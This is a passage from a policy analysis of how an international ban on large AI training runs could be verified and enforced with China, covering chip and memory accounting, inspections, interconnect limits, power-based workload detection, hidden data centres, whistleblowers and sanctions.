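| CXMT | About 115,000 GB of HBM | Memory stacks made and shipped |
| Packaging plant | 800 processors, of which 640 work | Dies and memory going in, processors and failures coming out |
| Server factory | 80 servers with eight processors each | Serial numbers and the buyer |
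| Transport | The same 80 servers | Advance notice, route and receipt |
| Data centre | 640 processors in racks | Serial numbers, connections and a test of whether the chips work |
| Use | Training or inference | Power, data traffic and the owner's record of the work |

SMIC could cheat most easily by misreporting its yield. If 45% of the dies work but it reports 40%, it can divert about 180 good dies from this batch, enough for 90 processors. At the same defect rate, Huawei's planned 2026 output of the 950 would take about 2,800 wafers a month. The same misreporting would then let SMIC divert 20,000 dies a month, enough for 10,000 processors before packaging losses. Yields vary from week to week, so inspectors could not detect this from production totals alone. They would have to see the test results and watch workers destroy the rejected dies.

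Counting the memory provides a second check. An extra 10,000 of the 950DT, the version for training, would need about half of the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use in an average month of 2026. A shortfall of that size at CXMT should be obvious. But the cheaper 950PR probably uses slower memory, similar to the kind made in enormous quantities for phones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large HBM and their specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic, but inspectors may have only the circuits to identify the 950PR.

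Chip inspectors would need cameras and people on the production line, because one person can carry a box of 25 wafers out of a factory. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray large vehicles. They did not need to go inside, because a missile is hard to smuggle out. The MIRI draft requires a factory to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track its output.

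At the data centre, inspectors compare the serial numbers with the register. Serial numbers alone are weak evidence because they can be copied. In the Supermicro smuggling case, according to the indictment, the defendants had already shipped the real servers to China, so they showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. Inspectors should therefore switch on a sample of chips and have each one prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key its maker stored in it.

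The sample can be small. Suppose someone has replaced 32 of the 640 processors with fakes, taking just over the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A random sample of 60 would include at least one fake 96% of the time. Someone who took only three processors would escape a single check about three times in four, but would almost certainly be caught if they did the same with a hundred batches.

### Limiting the links between chips

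Once the chips are in a watched data centre, inspectors have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. One approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. This needs only cameras, visits and slightly modified networking equipment, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

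The method works because training moves far more data than generating text does. When several groups of chips train a model together, they usually have to exchange their adjustments to the weights after every step. For a model with 100 billion weights, stored as 16-bit numbers, each exchange is 200 GB. Over a link of one gigabit per second, one exchange takes 27 minutes, and 100,000 exchanges take five years. A group that generates 100,000 words a second needs only a few thousandths of the link's capacity.

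But the low-bandwidth methods mentioned earlier need about a hundredth of the traffic, which cuts the five years to 19 days. Inspectors could slow the links by another factor of a hundred. That would still leave enough bandwidth for text, but owners might have to give up services that produce images or video.

The problem is worse with a low ceiling, because a single group of 128 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months without sending anything to the other groups. A group of 16 would need about five years, but its 1,280 GB of memory is too small for the largest models. LongCat-2.0, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights, which take up 1,600 GB even at one byte each. Slow links are therefore a good safeguard for a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but at 10^24 inspectors would need other checks as well.

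### Checking the owner's account

Inspectors can also ask the owner for a complete record of the chips' work. They pick pieces of the declared work at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. Then they add up the hours that the declared work accounts for. If the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden training run, the owner has kept to the agreement.

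Inspectors must account for more of a site's computation when the ceiling on training runs is lower. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the ceiling is 10^24 FLOP, a run that size would take about 3% of the total, so inspectors must account for about 97% to rule one out. With 100,000 chips, they must account for 99.7%. If the ceiling is 10^27 FLOP, even the larger site can't reach it in 90 days.

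Koopmanschap and Barten expect control over monitored chips to keep working well as the ceiling falls, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. They are right about cutting power to the chips, but checks that rely on balancing an account become less reliable, because smaller violations are harder to distinguish from errors.

Running work again also exposes the owner's code and weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this exposure with a device at the edge of the data centre, though the design is still only schematic. The device would record the time of all traffic in and out, along with a short fingerprint calculated from the data so that later changes could be detected. The owner would then have to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic.

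### Listening to the power supply

A chip's electricity use changes with its work, so inspectors might detect training by measuring that use from outside the chip. The best evidence comes from Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). He recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 while it trained a small model, ran it or sat idle. He then taught a detection program to recognize permitted work, without giving it any recordings of training.

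The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. Kimpson also summarises two other studies from 2026, which used programs that learned from labelled examples of training. Those programs were right 97% to 98% of the time in general, but detection fell to 43% against one unfamiliar disguise.

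Kimpson's method depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. In one test, he added 90 seconds of training to a recording of about half an hour. The program then completely missed one of the disguised forms of training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors can sometimes expose such a failure by running some training themselves to see whether the program detects it, but here it still detected undisguised training and would have passed that check.

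The experiment used one chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and it did not include an opponent who adapts the disguise to the detector. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips, which a large training run should produce.

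If none of these checks gives enough confidence, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. This is technically reliable, since an operator can cut the power to a whole site from one point. But Beijing wants AI used throughout its economy, so it would be unlikely to accept a treaty that often shut down its data centres.

### Which tools are ready?

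The simplest checks are closest to being ready for use. The table gives estimates by Scher and Thiergart, who assume the opponent is a well-resourced state with physical access to its own chips.

| Tool | Time until ready | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, counting chips in person | Less than a year | Access to sites |
| Joint control of data-centre gates | Less than two years | Access to sites |
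| Location checks by response time | Two to four years | Protecting the chip's secret key |
| Secure processor fitted beside each existing chip | One to two years, plus about a year to make and install them | Both sides must trust the device |
| Equivalent security built into new AI chips | Three to five years | Owners must replace their old chips |

Those estimates date from November 2024, and the last three assume that somebody does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress on security inside chips and still expected it to take two to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that the secure mode in Nvidia's H100, which can certify what a chip is running without revealing the code, suits small tasks on a single chip but not yet a training run across a whole cluster.

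*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. States could use these last three soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a Chinese engineer who reported a state project would take an enormous personal risk. The MIRI draft therefore offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

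Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Violating the 10^24 ceiling could take only about a hundred chips, so the layers might not catch it even if all six worked as intended.

### Inspectors at SMIC, CXMT and Huawei

Foreign companies can supply much of the data on what China has bought. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold, and ASML knows how many lithography machines it has delivered to China and which ones its engineers service. No foreign company can supply such data for the chips that Huawei sells within China, which are made by SMIC with memory from CXMT. The gap between outside estimates of China's 2025 chip output is thousands of times the number of chips a state would need to exceed 10^24 FLOP.

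Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could already keep track of all new chips, but their argument relies on a few foreign companies dominating production. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has its own supply chain and still consider monitoring feasible. That is plausible if China joins the ban and opens its factories to inspectors, and its membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that it can. Without that access, other countries would have to keep estimating Huawei's output from distributors' accounts and photographs of circuit boards.

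Beijing would have to admit inspectors to at least the following places:

- SMIC's advanced production lines, including those for phone processors, which could switch to AI chips;
- CXMT's HBM lines and those of smaller memory makers such as XMC;
- the packaging plants that join processors and memory;
- Huawei's own chip and server factories;
- Aishengna, which plans to build about 25 immersion DUV machines by the end of 2027, few enough to track one by one;
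- the Shenzhen laboratory that is trying to build an EUV machine.

Inspectors would also need old production records to check whether China's declared chips match what its factories have made. South Africa set a precedent in the early 1990s, when it opened the records of its enrichment plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency after dismantling its nuclear weapons. The inspectors worked through years of operating data to estimate how much uranium the country should have had. They could not account for every kilogram, even though South Africa wanted to convince them. A small error matters more with chips. Even if inspectors could confirm Huawei's 2026 output to within 1%, they could miss almost 9,000 H100-equivalents.

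Besides requiring China to grant access, the MIRI draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. SMIC might therefore have to stop improving its processes while it was still far behind TSMC. TSMC would have to stop too, which would preserve its lead. Washington and Beijing would both have to approve sales of chipmaking machines, so Washington could block ASML's deliveries to SMIC, and Beijing could block those to TSMC and Intel.

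The draft also provides for short-notice inspections of suspicious sites outside this routine. The host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and each country would receive at most 20 of these visits a year. Both the accused country and its accuser would have to approve the inspectors. China and the United States could veto any visit, including one to their own territory.

### What each side would want to keep secret

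SMIC's yields and methods are commercial secrets, and they also have military value. If American officials knew how many working chips SMIC makes and which imported parts it lacks, they would know where to tighten export controls. Inspectors might also find smuggled Nvidia chips or evidence that foreign suppliers have broken US law. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would use such findings for sanctions or prosecutions.

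The MIRI draft does little to reassure China. Inspectors on short-notice visits must report only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body has to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. This rule prevents officials from hiding evidence of a violation, but it also gives the American government whatever inspectors record in SMIC's factory.

American companies would have similar worries. Before any training run that needs approval, a developer would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to its code and training data. Inspectors could not take away any storage devices, but they could remember useful ideas they saw.

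TSMC has even more to lose, because Chinese inspectors might learn how to make chips that SMIC cannot. Taiwan's status also complicates inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips, though Beijing would then have a veto over the body that monitors Taiwan's most important company.

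Armed forces and intelligence agencies have data centres that neither side would willingly show to the other. For these, the draft allows fewer visits by foreigners and more automatic monitoring. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would choose such a site. Both sides would also need to trust the maker of the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two countries vet the devices together, since the United States would suspect that a Chinese sensor would miss training, and China would suspect that an American one would steal data.

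### Tracking exported chips

The United States may require tracking long before any treaty, because it wants to stop smuggling. The leading method uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. The time between them limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × response time / 2

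If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away, because light travels 300 km in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, could not reply that fast. The same test with a server in Hanoi would prove little, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away.

An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Ordinary internet connections are much slower than light, though, so the check has to allow for some delay, and an owner with a fast private line could use that margin to answer from further away. The owner could also extract the chip's key and put it in a device in Singapore. A chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or disconnected from the internet doesn't answer at all, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't show where the chip went.

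Researchers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software on the chips would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They think the method could be in use within about a year, while Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to four. The estimates probably differ mainly because Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling harder and more expensive, while Scher and Thiergart want a check that can withstand a determined state.

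A low-tech alternative is to ask an owner, without warning, to send a particular chip to the nearest US embassy or consulate within a day or two. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so this would not disrupt them much, but embassy staff would have to be able to recognise a fake chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan US bill, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described it as a proposal later that year. The bill leaves the method open, so measuring response times is only one possibility.

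China has already objected to tracking chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The complaint suited Beijing's efforts to steer companies towards Chinese chips, but it had some basis. Reporting a chip's location to a foreign company would reveal something about China's data centres to that company, and some American proposals would also let a regulator disable chips remotely. China might accept a tracker in a treaty if it had helped to design and inspect it. If Washington imposes one alone, China will have another reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips the American system cannot track.

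### Do export controls help or hurt a later agreement?

Scher and Thiergart think export controls could make a later agreement easier to verify. If the controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries, fewer governments have to join and fewer sites need inspectors. The controls also limit how many chips China has, and so what it could do if it refused to join or left. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also help, because SMIC's advanced production is easier to find and watch while it depends on machines that ASML sold and services.

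The case against the export controls starts with a complaint by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that they have encouraged China to develop its own chips. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, so he is not neutral. But if he is right, the controls have also replaced chips that foreign governments could count with chips that they can't. A legally exported Nvidia chip has an invoice and a serial number, and its maker is outside China. A smuggled one also has a serial number, but there is no reliable record of where it is. For most Huawei chips, foreign governments have neither a serial number nor a location. By ChinaTalk's estimates, legal imports made up only about a quarter of the compute inside China at the end of 2025.

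Which effect matters more depends on whether China joins. If it refuses, a smaller stock is better. If it joins, inspectors will have to trace its past production, and a large stock of Nvidia chips with good records might be easier to verify than a smaller one from Huawei and smugglers. This advantage would be greatest under a low ceiling, where a few hundred missing chips matter.

The controls are not the only cause of China's separate supply chain. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and in 2026 it turned away H200s that Washington was willing to sell. Lifting the controls today would therefore add many countable chips to China's stock only if Beijing let them in, and it would not make SMIC's output easier to observe.

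Washington could instead offer China access to chips in exchange for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign customers use its chips, it could replace some of its sweeping bans with narrower rules. China might get H200s or better for data centres that accept monitoring. Both governments could test registers, sensors and joint visits at a few sites before either had to stop training large models. The offer would be worth less to Beijing as Huawei's chips improve.

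## Could China hide a data centre large enough to matter?

Inspectors can only check the chips they know about. If China did not declare all its chips when it joined a ban, other states would have to find the rest. They would probably fail to find a cluster just large enough to break the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Hiding a site that could reach 10^27 FLOP within a year would be much harder, but not impossible.

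### What gives a site away

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment as well as a large power supply. Both are hard to conceal. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking large data centres lists three features that distinguish them in satellite images: cooling equipment, backup generators and the substations that connect them to the grid.

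Construction is visible too. Images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts can also go back through old images, so a state that finished a site before signing an agreement would still have left a record of building it.

Researchers using public sources can learn a lot about a site once they know where it is. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated that one American site had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computers. The estimate draws on satellite images, regulatory filings, data on the available chips and a model of the cooling equipment. An undeclared Chinese site would have no regulatory filings of this kind.

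Data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' records could reveal where those parts went. But many of the suppliers to a Chinese site would be Chinese, so other governments would need a right to see their records.

A large site also needs people to repair it, and any of them could reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). Staff can clear some faults with software, but they have to replace broken chips and clean cables by hand.

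### How much shows at each size

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits in a building of 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site this size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.

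A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 MW and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, a hotel or a mid-size office. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its air conditioning looks like the units on 43% of American commercial buildings.

The best evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

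Four sites are too few to show how visible small data centres are in general. A program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it can't show where in that range recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

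Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than finding one in a country the size of China. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them. It adds that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. Clymer's program recognised every site above 10 MW, a tenth of that size.

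Analysts could run such a program on images of the whole country, but it would raise false alarms. If it checked a million large buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, there would be 1,000 buildings to inspect. At the MIRI draft's limit of 20 short-notice inspections a year, visiting them all would take 50 years.

Electricity records could shorten the list of possible sites, because a data centre draws a lot of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and a 1 MW data centre uses about as much as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. China's electricity companies would also have to share their records, and a data centre with its own generators might not appear in them.

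### What has changed since 2023

Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023, with 70% confidence, that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW. They estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, say Pilz and Heim probably undercounted the larger sites because they lacked data on Chinese facilities and on data centres that companies run for themselves.

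The count is now out of date. Governments and AI developers are investing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars in very large data centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At Omaha's ratio of power to compute, the AI chips that companies had bought by the end of 2025 would need about 24,000 MW, the same as 2,400 sites of 10 MW each.

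China has also built data centres quickly, and the more large ones it has, the less a new one stands out. It aimed to have 105 exaflops of AI compute by 2025, according to *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP. If that target refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 106,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that the compute inside China at the end of 2025 was 17 times the target.

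Newer chips also do more work with the same power. Epoch AI expects the Omaha site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW of power in 2028. At that ratio, 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,400 today. Huawei's Ascend chips need more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so a hidden cluster of them would be easier to spot than an equally fast cluster of smuggled Nvidia chips.

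### When a state tries to hide a site

The size limits above apply to data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its work, nobody can fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Their range is a judgment based on the weaknesses of each detection method, since nobody has tested those methods against a state hiding a data centre.

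Baker and colleagues similarly expect inspectors to struggle to find sites that are underwater or otherwise hidden, if their operators are careful about secrecy.

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a model in a seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that the state could power and cool the site, but that repairs would be extremely difficult. Building it would also require specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, and the world has only about 60 such ships. Satellites can watch the shipyards and the ships. Once the site was running, its heat would usually disperse before producing a detectable warm patch on the surface.

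They think a cheat would be more likely to choose an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, because technicians could reach the machines. An underground site still has to release its heat somewhere. Vibration sensors could help confirm that something is running below ground, but they have to be close to it, so they can't be used to search a whole country.

A state could also divide its chips among many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers an evader with thousands of chips in clusters too small to require reporting. No site would look like a large data centre, but the sites would have to exchange data, and each extra one would need deliveries and maintenance. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve, which is one reason they would rather track chips than rely on finding secret data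 centres.

### How many chips are missing?

Epoch AI counts 20.2 million leading AI chips in the world, of which about 4.5 million have no named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide these into 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

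These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world total, which gives a total of about 20 million.

A million chips is a poor upper limit on how many China could hide. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show where it is, and Beijing could order a well-known company to move its chips to a secret site. Epoch AI also counts Chinese customers as a single group, so its data don't show which Chinese company owns which chips. Smuggled chips may still be listed under the foreign company that first bought them.

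By the estimates in earlier sections, China will have almost 3 million H100-equivalents on its territory by the end of 2026. A hidden cluster of 100,000 would be about 3% of that, and one of 10,000 about 0.3%. Estimates of China's total are uncertain by far more than 3%, so outsiders couldn't detect either cluster by subtracting the declared chips from the estimated total.

The problem would be easier if inspectors tracked all new chips. A hidden cluster could then not grow, and its operators would struggle to replace broken chips. The danger would come mainly from chips China had set aside before the agreement began.

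The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if China started a year before a deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group puts the chance that the true figure is in this range at 80%. The estimate accompanies *AI 2040*, the group's scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and is quoted in a comment on a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*.

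Those percentages of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 give a hidden stock of 20,000 to 280,000. The group's median estimate is much higher, at 1.5 million. That estimate fits the group's percentage range only if the world has more than 100 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, so waiting for a deal may greatly increase what a state can hide. People in the discussion disagreed about whether the 1.5 million already allows for the chance of detection. The group reports substantial uncertainty and differing intuitions among its members.

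### What a hidden cluster could do

At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the following amount of training in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Hidden cluster | Approximate power | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
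| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 | 290 days | 790 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 100–150 MW | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7 hours | 41 weeks |

In 100 days, 10,000 H100s could supply 35 times the MIRI draft's ceiling on training compute. That is enough to train eight models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, or one on the scale of GPT-4 with some compute left over. But it is only 7% of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute and 3.5% of the highest proposed ceiling, 10^27 FLOP. In the same 100 days, 100,000 H100s could supply about 70% of Grok 4's total and 35% of that ceiling.

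On these figures, if inspectors searching for buildings found every site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents but nothing smaller, the largest cluster they missed could perform almost 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. They would have to rely on chip records and informants to enforce a lower ceiling. If a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the figure would rise to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is above every ceiling in the proposals.

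### Would spies find what satellites miss?

Governments have better tools than researchers who rely on public information. Their satellites take sharper pictures, and their agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and compare what they learn from each. If satellites, purchase records and informants each had a 50% chance of revealing a site, and these chances were independent, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would reveal it. In practice the chances are not independent, because a smaller site is harder to see, needs fewer parts and employs fewer people.

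Open-source researchers have found large secret projects in China without any of those tools. In 2021, for example, they used commercial satellite images to identify about 120 missile silos under construction in the desert of Gansu province. But rows of silos in a desert are much easier to recognise than servers in an industrial district.

Recruiting informants in China is dangerous. Between 2010 and 2012, Chinese authorities broke up a network of CIA sources and killed or imprisoned more than a dozen, according to later American press reports. Other states therefore can't assume they would have an informant inside a secret AI project.

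A secret data centre is much harder to hide if many people are involved. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls people the leakiest part of any secret project and notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. Soviet spies among its scientists passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow.

A hidden AI project could be much smaller. If each participant had a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government about it, a project with 500 people would have a 22% chance of staying secret for three years, and one with 100 people would have a 74% chance. The real rate is unknown and probably differs widely between countries.

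Beri and Baker (2026) studied people who had reported wrongdoing. Only 13% reported anonymously, and 57% to 67% suffered retaliation. Many also had to overcome social pressure and doubts that anyone would act on their report. The study included only people who spoke up, so it doesn't measure how many others stayed silent. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would risk much harsher punishment than losing a career.

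The longer a secret project runs, the more likely other states are to discover it. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took about five years to complete a project that needed 10^29 FLOP with present methods. If other states had a 20% chance of discovering the project each year, it would have a one-in-three chance of staying secret for that long. At 40% a year, that chance would fall to 8%. But 10,000 H100s could break a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in only three days, so other states would have to find the site before the run began or learn about it afterwards.

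### Two secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its secret work on such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially served civilian medicine. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

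The West did not learn the programme's true scale until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. By then the programme employed tens of thousands of people. At the leak rate assumed above, 30,000 people would have produced about 30 informants a year. The actual rate was clearly far lower, partly because many employees knew little about work outside their own laboratory. This is strong evidence against relying on insiders to expose a secret project in a closed society.

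Iran built its Fordow uranium enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain near Qom. Western intelligence agencies had watched the site for several years before the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, only days after Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about it. The plant was unfinished and did not begin enriching uranium until about two years later.

A large new AI site under a mountain would resemble Fordow, and intelligence agencies might well find it before it was ready. A smaller one in an existing industrial district would be more like Biopreparat, whose buildings had a plausible civilian purpose. But a secret AI project has to obtain thousands of chips from a few factories, whereas a biological weapons programme can grow its material from a small sample. A serious AI ban would also have inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacked.

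The nuclear record is mixed as well. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds that the International Atomic Energy Agency's older inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Even so, none of those weapons programmes produced a bomb before other states discovered it or the country abandoned it. Stronger inspection systems have had no known major failures, but few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them, and undiscovered violations would not appear in the record.

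No detection system will remove all doubt, so governments would have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same question in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. War on the Rocks points out that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

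An AI agreement could copy that compromise and ban only training runs too large to hide. If a search could find every site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, the ceiling would have to be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. But if better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model by a factor of three each year, within two years that ceiling would allow a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today.

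## What could other states do if China refused or cheated?

If other states caught China training a forbidden model, they would still have to stop it. They could impose sanctions, cut off chips and equipment, sabotage the project or, in the extreme case, bomb it. Most of these measures would slow the project without stopping it, and the most forceful could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Who would decide that China had broken the ban?

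Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of cheating has to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, call for sanctions or order the state to give up hardware. It can also recommend "Protective Actions", the draft's term for measures ranging from cyberattacks to air strikes.

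China sits on that council, which decides by consensus, so China could block any finding against itself. The draft therefore lets each member act alone if it has credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Unless the case is urgent, the member must first try milder measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, where China has a veto.

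Members also promise not to retaliate against a proportionate Protective Action. China would have made that promise, but a government secretly breaking the rest of the agreement is unlikely to keep it. The treaty draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* lets a majority of its 15-member council decide, so the council could condemn China, but it would have no better means of making China stop.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need three days to pass 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the five days allowed for an explanation. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would leave time for a dispute.

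### Sanctions

China exported about $3.6 trillion in goods in 2024, so broad sanctions would hurt the countries that imposed them. In 2023 the Atlantic Council and the Rhodium Group estimated that the toughest sanctions the G7 might impose on China over Taiwan would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows at immediate risk.

Russia's experience suggests that economic pressure may not change a determined government's policy. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut off much of Russia's trade. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% that year, then grew by more than 3% in each of the next two years, and Russia continued the war in Ukraine. It had help from China, which bought its oil and sold it machinery and electronics. China itself has no trading partner that could help it as much.

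Narrow sanctions can hurt a company quickly. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in a year, but by 2024 it had recovered most of the loss.

MIRI also proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside the agreement. The ban would affect Chinese companies with many foreign customers, but not a secret state project. It would also not cover China's open-weight models, which foreigners can run themselves.

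### Cutting off chips, machines and engineers

Under the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It*, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state outside the treaty. Sales of other advanced chips, defined as those made on a 28 nm process or better, would also need permission. That includes the main processor of practically every new phone, so the rule would go far beyond present US export controls. China imported about $385 billion of chips in 2024, although many left again inside exported electronics.

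A cut-off would not remove the almost 3 million H100-equivalents that China will have on its territory by the end of 2026. MIRI expects a non-member's stock to shrink gradually as chips wear out and become obsolete, but gives no rate.

Meta's records from training Llama 3 allow a rough estimate. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 220 interruptions that it attributed to faulty chips or their memory. If every one of these faults had destroyed a chip, the loss over a year would be

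220 × (365 / 54) / 16,384 ≈ 9%

The true rate of permanent failures is probably lower, because a restart fixes some faults. Ascend chips may fail more often. The table starts with 3 million H100-equivalents and assumes that China gets no replacements.

| Chips lost each year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Time until 100,000 are left |
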